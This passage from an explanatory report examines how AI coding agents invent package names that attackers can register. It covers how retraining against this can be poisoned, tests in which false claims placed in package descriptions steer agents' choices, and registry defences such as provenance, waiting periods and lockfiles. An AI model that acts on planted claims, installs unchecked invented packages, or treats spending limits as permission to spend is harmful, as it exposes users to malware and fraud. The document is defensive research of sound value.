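Most mistakes are not shared this widely. On average, two models shared 22% of their combined list of invented names. The highest overlap was 34%, between DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini. Anthropic's two models shared only 18%, so even models from the same company can make quite different mistakes. The smaller of the two, Claude Haiku 4.5, also invented names slightly less often than the larger, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

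### When agents' mistakes become training data

Retraining helps only if the new data are at least as trustworthy as the old. Invented package names used to be rare in published code because a program that asks for a missing package usually fails. Forgery makes that failure less likely, because once someone registers an invented name, the installation succeeds, and a hostile package could even do the job the programmer wanted. The code may then end up in a public repository and in a later model's training data, where the name appears in what looks like a working program.

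Human approval may not catch the mistake. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who learn from an AI system's annotations and then confirm its suggestions, giving approval that the system uses as evidence that it was right. Programmers who accept an agent's choice of package without checking it would create the same kind of feedback loop.

Training a model repeatedly on its own output can also cause model collapse, in which the output becomes less varied and eventually repetitive. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe the effect as irreversible, though they cite work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues on avoiding it by adding generated data to real data. Unlike forgery, model collapse needs no attacker, but in both cases developers need a way to separate good examples from bad ones before training on them.

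### Training a model not to invent packages

Spracklen and colleagues developed a method called adaptive unlearning, which trains a model on its own answers after checking them. The model answers a programming request, and software compares the packages it names with a saved copy of the list of packages on PyPI. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

total loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × loss on invented names + 1.00 × loss on everything else.

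The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write real names and less likely to write invented ones. Its last term keeps the rest of the model's writing close to what it was before. Once a request stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of training on it, the model rewords the request and the process continues. Otherwise, the model might learn only to avoid mistakes on particular questions.

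The researchers tested the method on two open coding models:

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 16 billion parameters | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4% | 73.2% |

The starting rates are high because the researchers trained on 20 requests chosen because they produced many invented names. They tested the trained model on two new wordings of each request, so the experiment shows that the improvement survives rewording, but not that it extends to different programming tasks.

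The retraining method treats a package name as real if it is in the registry. Suppose a model often invents a certain name, and an attacker registers it before the developer saves the list of registered names. The software will then label the name as genuine, and training will make the model more likely to write it. Spracklen and colleagues call this oracle poisoning and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it. The measured rate of invented names would even fall, because this name would no longer count as invented. Training would reinforce a dangerous mistake while removing harmless ones, since an attempt to install an unregistered package simply fails.

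Churilov found that people registered about 1% of invented names within six months, which suggests that such cases are rare so far. Spracklen and colleagues recommend checking the saved list for hostile registrations before training. An older list would contain fewer of them, but it would also lead the model to avoid genuine new packages. The earlier versions of Churilov's paper used an outdated list, and of the 1,394 mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5 that they counted as invented packages, 51 were of packages that already existed when the model named them.

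A developer could also suppress names that aren't on the list without reinforcing those that are, so an attacker's name would gain nothing directly from being listed. In the tests, the smaller model then invented 12.4% of names, compared with 2.6% under the full method. The larger model invented 7.1%, nearly as low as with the full method, but its coding score dropped to 62.0%.

*PackMonitor* checks package names as the model writes. It aims to eliminate invented names completely, which it reports that further training has not achieved. Checking names this way doesn't avoid the problem, because an attacker's package would still pass any test of only whether a package exists.

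### Does an agent need to predict how forgers will respond?

Developers may not be able to anticipate every forger, so they may still have to catch up with some. Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons to think that no system can fully predict how others will respond to its deployment.

- **Novelty.** Releasing a capable system on a large scale creates situations that have never existed, so past data cannot show how people will behave in them.
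- **Reflexivity.** People respond to predictions about themselves. If forgers learn that an agent expects misspelt package names, they can choose names of another kind.
- **Combinatorial explosion.** People, organisations and other AI systems all have their own aims, and the ways they might act together are too numerous to model. Developers can simplify by assuming that the others won't change, but this is the assumption that caused the trouble in the first place.

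The argument is convincing as a case against perfect prediction. A forecast that affects people's behavior can still be correct if their response varies smoothly with the forecast. But forgers have an incentive to make an agent's predictions fail, and a developer can't list everything they might try.

An agent may not need a forecast, though, if it follows a rule that works reasonably well under many different responses from forgers. For example, the earlier signal has reliability 0.9 − εθ when an agent acts on it a share θ of the time. Each time it acts, the agent gains 1 if the signal is honest and loses 1 if it is forged. Suppose the developer doesn't know whether ε, the strength of the forgers' response, is 0.5 or 1.2.

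| How often the agent acts on the signal | Average payoff if ε = 0.5 | Average payoff if ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time, as the old data suggest | −0.09 | −0.90 |
| 20% of the time, whatever ε is | 0.12 | 0.064 |
| The best share for each ε (40% or about 17%) | 0.16 | 0.067 |

Acting on the signal 20% of the time gives a positive payoff in both cases, so the developer doesn't have to predict which will occur. When forgers respond strongly, it does almost as well as the best possible choice. It would break even at ε = 2 and lose above that, so the developer still needs some idea of how large ε could be. If ε is 0.5, the agent gains a quarter less than it could have, because it ignores many honest signals.

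The Kenyan phone experiment gives some evidence that a rule can work even when the forecast behind it is poor. The researchers' model greatly overestimated the standard rule's error once people knew the rule, but the robust rule they designed using the same model still did better than the standard one.

Trivedi and colleagues' own argument allows for this approach. They describe people's adaptations as uncertain in detail but "predictable in kind". A developer may not know which names forgers will register next, but can expect them to choose ones that agents are likely to install.

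It is harder to find out whether a rule holds up, because a test with a fixed set of forgeries can't show what happens when forgers learn the rule. Trivedi and colleagues therefore call for dynamic evaluation, in which the other participants change their strategies in response to the system under test. They think existing tests meet only some of the requirements. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also calls for developers to design and test defences against attackers who adapt. *BrowseSafe++* includes a tool that revises prompt injections based on how the target agent reacts. A similar tool for forged signals would have to vary names, reviews and sources, and account for what each change costs the forger.

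### Learning after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argued in *Position* (June 2026) that many AI systems should never stop learning. Developers usually train a system, release it in a fixed form, and retrain it when its performance declines. Behdin and colleagues think this wastes information when a system is too limited to have learned everything it needs and still receives a reward signal, a measure of how well it is doing. They point out that the world can change because of the system's own actions, outside causes, or a change in its owners' goals, and that any system will eventually meet situations it has never seen.

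Two deployed systems show that continual learning can work on a large scale. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers can release a model, collect users' reactions and prepare the next update within two hours. Because of this training, the tool made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride company Lyft introduced a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers, and it brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

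Frequent retraining would shorten the delay in responding to forgeries. It could also steady the feedback loop described by performative prediction, because a model's reliance on a signal can swing less when the developer retrains before forgers have fully responded.

However, neither Cursor nor Lyft was dealing with people who wanted to deceive the system. At Lyft, conditions changed mainly because each match the system made moved a driver to a different part of the city. Those drivers were not disguising anything, and a completed ride is good evidence that the match worked. But when a programmer accepts a suggestion, that shows only that it looked right at the time. A hostile package with a plausible name might look right too, and a system that learned from acceptances would then trust the forgery more with each update. Sellers could also deal honestly until agents learned to trust them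 and then cheat, as the simulated sellers in Lei and colleagues' market planned to do.

Fast updates also leave less time for checking. Lyft's team wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and ran extensive experiments before using the system worldwide. The most useful feedback on a hostile package may come long after an agent installs it. If a registry took 12 weeks to find and remove the package, an agent updated every two hours would go through about 1,000 updates before its developer learned that the package was hostile.

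## What could make signals costly to forge again?

Retraining deals with forgeries only after someone has discovered them. Registries and developers can try to deter forgers by making forgery harder or less rewarding. They can also let an agent act on a decision someone has already made and recorded, so it doesn't have to interpret the signal.

| Measure | What it changes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
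| Blocked and reserved package names | Cost | In use on PyPI and npm |
| Trusted publishing and signed provenance | Cost | In use, but optional |
| Verifiable credentials | Cost | Published web standard |
| Checking who may make a claim | Cost | Proposed |
| Waiting periods | Reward | In use in many package managers, proposed in others |
| Spending limits | Reward | Common on payment cards, with signed limits for agents proposed |
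| Human confirmation | Reward | In use |
| Lockfiles and approved lists | Reliance | In use |

### Blocking names

A registry can stop anyone from forging a particular name by refusing to register it. PyPI refuses some names because they pose a security risk or resemble an existing library. When it compares a new name with existing ones, it also ignores punctuation and treats easily confused characters, such as the letter O and zero, as the same. npm has a similar rule about punctuation, so nobody can register reactnative because react-native exists.

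When npm removes malware, it often puts an empty package under the same name, so anyone who requests that name gets a harmless placeholder. It has done this with the malicious package unused-imports, according to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*. On PyPI, an attempt to install a prohibited name fails, which has the advantage of revealing the mistake.

These rules can block many invented names. Outsiders could register fewer than half of the Python names on Churilov's original list, although some of the others may have belonged to existing packages.

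PyPI usually prohibits an invented name only after someone reports it, and until then it can be registered. In Unit 42's cases, someone registered each domain weeks after the researchers first recorded it, which suggests that defenders could sometimes act first. But they would have to query every new model, and it isn't clear whose job that is. In the forum thread *Slopsquatting for the common good*, two volunteers said they had begun registering likely names. One reply told them to ask PyPI to prohibit the names instead, and another said that the problem was the responsibility of people who code with AI.

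### Tying a package to its source

Publishers used to prove their identity to a registry with a long-lived secret token, which a thief could use as easily as its owner. With trusted publishing, the publisher instead tells the registry which code repository and which automated build may release the package. When the build runs, its hosting service issues a signed identity token, which the registry exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. npm also attaches a signed record called provenance, which GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes as cryptographic proof of the package's source and build environment.

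Provenance comes closer to Spence's condition than a package name does, because publishing as a known project is easy for its owner and hard for a stranger. It does much less against slopsquatting. Someone who registers a package name that a model invented can build the package in their own repository and get accurate provenance for it, so only a reader who knows which repository to expect will notice anything wrong.

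Provenance can still help expose stolen accounts. Endor Labs' *npm malware compromises keyv and cacheable with 500m weekly downloads* counted 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages in one campaign. These typically spread through stolen tokens and lacked provenance. GitHub notes that when a package stops using trusted publishing, people treat this as a reason to investigate. But an attacker who takes over the build process gets valid provenance too. On 1 June 2026, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages carried malware that stole login details. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, they had valid provenance and passed every other trust check before publication. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

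In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in npm's trusted publishing. npm identified repositories by name instead of by the permanent number GitHub gives each one. If an owner renamed or deleted a repository, a stranger could claim the old name and use it to publish new versions of someone else's package. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. A hostile release would have had valid provenance naming the stranger's repository. *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (The Hacker News, 2026) says the flaw affected only repositories that had not yet published a version of the package, because npm recorded the permanent number at the first release.

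The system was supposed to replace trust in names, but it relied on a name that strangers could claim for free. Bloom reported this flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw in the meantime. Permission to publish now expires after 48 hours unless the publisher uses it.

### A costly signal that people ignored

Readers also have to notice a signal and understand it. Extended validation (EV) certificates, which date from 2007, were meant to provide the assurance that many people wrongly took from the browser padlock. Before issuing one, a certificate company checked that a business legally existed, operated at a real address, and had authorized the applicant to act for it. Browsers then showed the business's name beside the web address, often in green. A phisher could get an ordinary certificate for free but needed a registered business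 to get an EV certificate.

Even an accurate name could mislead. In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained a genuine EV certificate for it. His company could share a name with the well-known payments company because company names are not unique across American states. The certificate also did not establish that a business was honest.

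The bigger problem was that people took little notice. Google's research found that they did not seem to behave more cautiously when the browser changed or removed the company name. The name could protect a customer on a fake banking site only if they remembered that the real site displayed one and noticed that it was missing. In autumn 2019, Chrome and Firefox moved the name into a panel that people have to open.

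Programmers overlook signals too. *PEP 752* proposes letting organisations reserve the beginnings of package names on PyPI. When the proposal was discussed, one user of NuGet, a registry for Microsoft's .NET software, said they had never known that NuGet had such a system.

An agent could check a company name on every visit, so a signal meant for software need not fail through inattention. But the agent would need to know which company to expect, and it could infer too much from the result.

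### Signed claims and the right to make them

A verifiable credential is a digital statement, signed by its issuer, that software can check. For example, a business register could sign a statement that a shop is a registered company, and the shop could show it to any agent. The signature proves who issued the statement and that nobody has altered it. The agent still has to decide whether to trust that issuer on that subject.

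Models can misread signatures much as people misread the padlock. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) asked agents to choose between two software packages. The description of the worse package contained a false claim about the better one, for example that its developers had stopped maintaining it. This claim changed the choice in all 72 cases without a signature and in 69 with one. The signature was genuine but only linked the package to its publisher, yet in half of the replies the model cited it as a reason to believe the publisher's claim about a competitor.

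Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a publisher has standing to make a claim, meaning the right to speak on that subject. If s is the speaker, u is the party the claim is about and p is the kind of claim, the rule is

accept the claim if s = u, or if s is in AUTHORITY(p).

AUTHORITY(p) is the set of speakers the platform has authorised to make claims of that kind. A publisher may describe its own package, and a platform could authorise a security team to report dangerous flaws in other people's packages. A competitor may not declare a publisher's package defunct. A registry can apply the rule without checking whether the claim is true, because it already knows who published each description.

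In practice, a language model has to find the claims in ordinary prose. Software then deletes the offending sentence before the agent chooses. The researchers compared this with other defences on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite:

| Defence | False claims that still worked | Honest choices that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the publisher as the speaker | 72 of 72 | 6.2% |
| Name the publisher and add a warning | 51 of 72 | 9.3% |
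| Delete the sentence | 0 of 72 | 2.6% |
| Delete the whole description | 0 of 72 | 21.0% |

Telling the agent who was speaking had no effect on its own. The agent repeated the attribution and then reasoned as if the claim were true. When the software deleted sentences only from descriptions that failed the standing check, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded on two models, and it changed none of 348 honest choices. The check added about 13% to the cost of a decision. Across 13 other models, the false claims worked in 50.7% of decisions, and deleting the sentence prevented about nine-tenths of those successes.

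The researchers wrote the false claims themselves, so these results don't show how common such claims are. They ran the check with two models, which together flagged eight real pairs of packages but agreed on only two. The rule also allows anything publishers write about their own products. An attacker could publish a hostile package under an invented name and describe it as safe and useful, and the check would let it through.

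### Reducing the reward

Waiting periods reduce a forger's expected gain, so a forgery may not be worth making even if it is easy. Software with a waiting period ignores any package version published in, say, the past seven days, which gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malware. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites a review by William Woodruff of ten attacks, eight of which had less than a week to do harm. Five JavaScript package managers added the option within six months, and the main Python installers now have it too. It is still only a proposal for Go, Composer and Dart.

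Few projects delayed package updates when they had to turn the option on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) looked at 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9%) had set a delay, most often seven days, and none of those had dropped it entirely. In July, GitHub made a three-day delay the default, except for security fixes.

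That default won't stop an agent from installing a package whose name it invented, because it covers only updates to packages that a project already uses. A delay in the package manager can cover new packages too, but it helps only if someone examines them during the wait. Suppose that scanners and users have a 30% chance each day of catching malware in a popular package and a 2% chance in an obscure one. After seven days, the malware would have an 8% chance of remaining undetected in the popular package and an 87% chance in the obscure one. Woodruff's figure is therefore a poor guide to slopsquatting, where hardly anyone may look at the package before its first victim installs it. A seven-day rule also doesn't delay a package that has been in the registry for a month.

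*on dependency cooldowns* (2025) objects that waiting before installing new releases delays bug fixes and security patches, and doubts that it prevents many attacks. Exempting security fixes from the wait solves part of this problem if publishers label them correctly. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* argues that those who wait use everyone else as test subjects, and proposes that registries hold back each release for everybody. npm offers an optional version of this, which holds a release in a queue until a maintainer approves it using two-factor authentication. Since September 2026, npm has had to scan a queued release for malware before a maintainer can approve it, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026).

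npm's version 12 reduces the reward in another way, by turning off the scripts that packages could run during installation. A hostile package can still do harm when a program uses it, but installing it by mistake no longer has to be enough.

A spending limit on an agent caps what a forger can gain by deceiving it. A fake shop that costs $1,000 to set up and deceives 20 agents makes a $3,000 profit if each pays $200, but loses $200 if a limit stops each at $40. The limit doesn't help the agent choose better. Louck and colleagues say that their earlier proposal for a payments protocol ties each purchase to what the user authorised and bounds the possible loss, but cannot detect when a false claim led to the purchase. Some agents in Wu and colleagues' tests treated a limit as permission to spend.

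**Human confirmation.** Asking a person to approve each step takes a lot of time and may achieve little. Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine (reported in Adebayo, 2026, *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*). At 30 seconds each, checking them would take nearly three hours, and many of the checks would probably be cursory, since users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of its permission prompts. Confirmation is better reserved for actions that nobody can undo, such as payments or publishing software. The software that runs the agent should enforce this requirement, because in Wu and colleagues' tests, telling agents that payments were irreversible hardly changed their behavior.

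### Replacing inference with a record

An agent that installs only from an approved list doesn't have to judge whether a package's name sounds right. A lockfile is a narrower control that records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a digital fingerprint of its contents, so that later installations fetch the same code. Both are common in software development, and neither requires predicting what forgers will do.

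A common but weaker precaution is to check that a package exists. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) shows that this check can accept the wrong package and reject correct code. A study by Raj and Sahu found that half of the invented names its system flagged already belonged to packages on PyPI, many of them poor imitations of well-known projects. In one of its examples, a model gives a short name for a tool that extracts tables from PDF files, but that name belongs to an unrelated program last updated in 2012. Some correct code also fails the check because it refers to components that have no registry entry of their own.

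Schipper's records suggest that an approved list could be manageable. In August 2026, his agents proposed 121 install commands, which named only 34 different packages. A person could have reviewed those 34 once instead of approving 121 commands. This was one developer in one month, and the count leaves out the packages' own dependencies.

Recording exact versions also protects against later changes. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an instruction file for agents was harmless when reviewed but became dangerous once someone published a hostile version of a package it used. Reviewers could not have found the malware because it did not exist yet. The paper concludes that specifying the package's exact version in advance would have prevented this with almost no extra work for the file's author.

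But a lockfile preserves bad decisions as well as good ones. If an agent guesses a package name and nobody checks it before it enters the file, every later installation will use the guessed package. Pinned versions also go out of date, so someone has to keep approving updates.

### What newcomers lose

An approved list favours packages that people already know. A new project must be on the list to attract the users it needs to qualify for it. If many agents used similar lists, a better package could remain unused for years, and a count of prevented attacks would not include that harm.

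Measures against mass registration can also affect honest people. In 2025, a user told PyPI that a model had recommended a package that did not exist, which led PyPI to a set of accounts that had created 1,525 empty projects. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes how the site stopped accepting new registrations from the email provider those accounts had used. Honest programmers who used that provider had to find another one to register, and the people behind the accounts could do the same.

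Whoever runs the checks gains power over everyone who has to pass them. Help Net Security's *After Shai-Hulud, GitHub tightens npm publishing security* reported that when GitHub was planning wider use of trusted publishing on npm, which it owns, the system accepted builds only from GitHub's own service and its competitor GitLab. GitHub added a third provider, CircleCI, in April 2026. The standing proposal would raise similar disputes, because a platform would decide whose warnings about other people's products an agent can read. If the platform left independent security researchers out of AUTHORITY(p), the software could delete a true warning about a dangerous package.

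Waiting periods are easier on newcomers, since a first release by an unknown programmer becomes eligible after seven days, just like one from a large company. Exemptions remove that advantage. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, waits two hours before automatically updating an extension, but skips the wait for trusted publishers, including Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.
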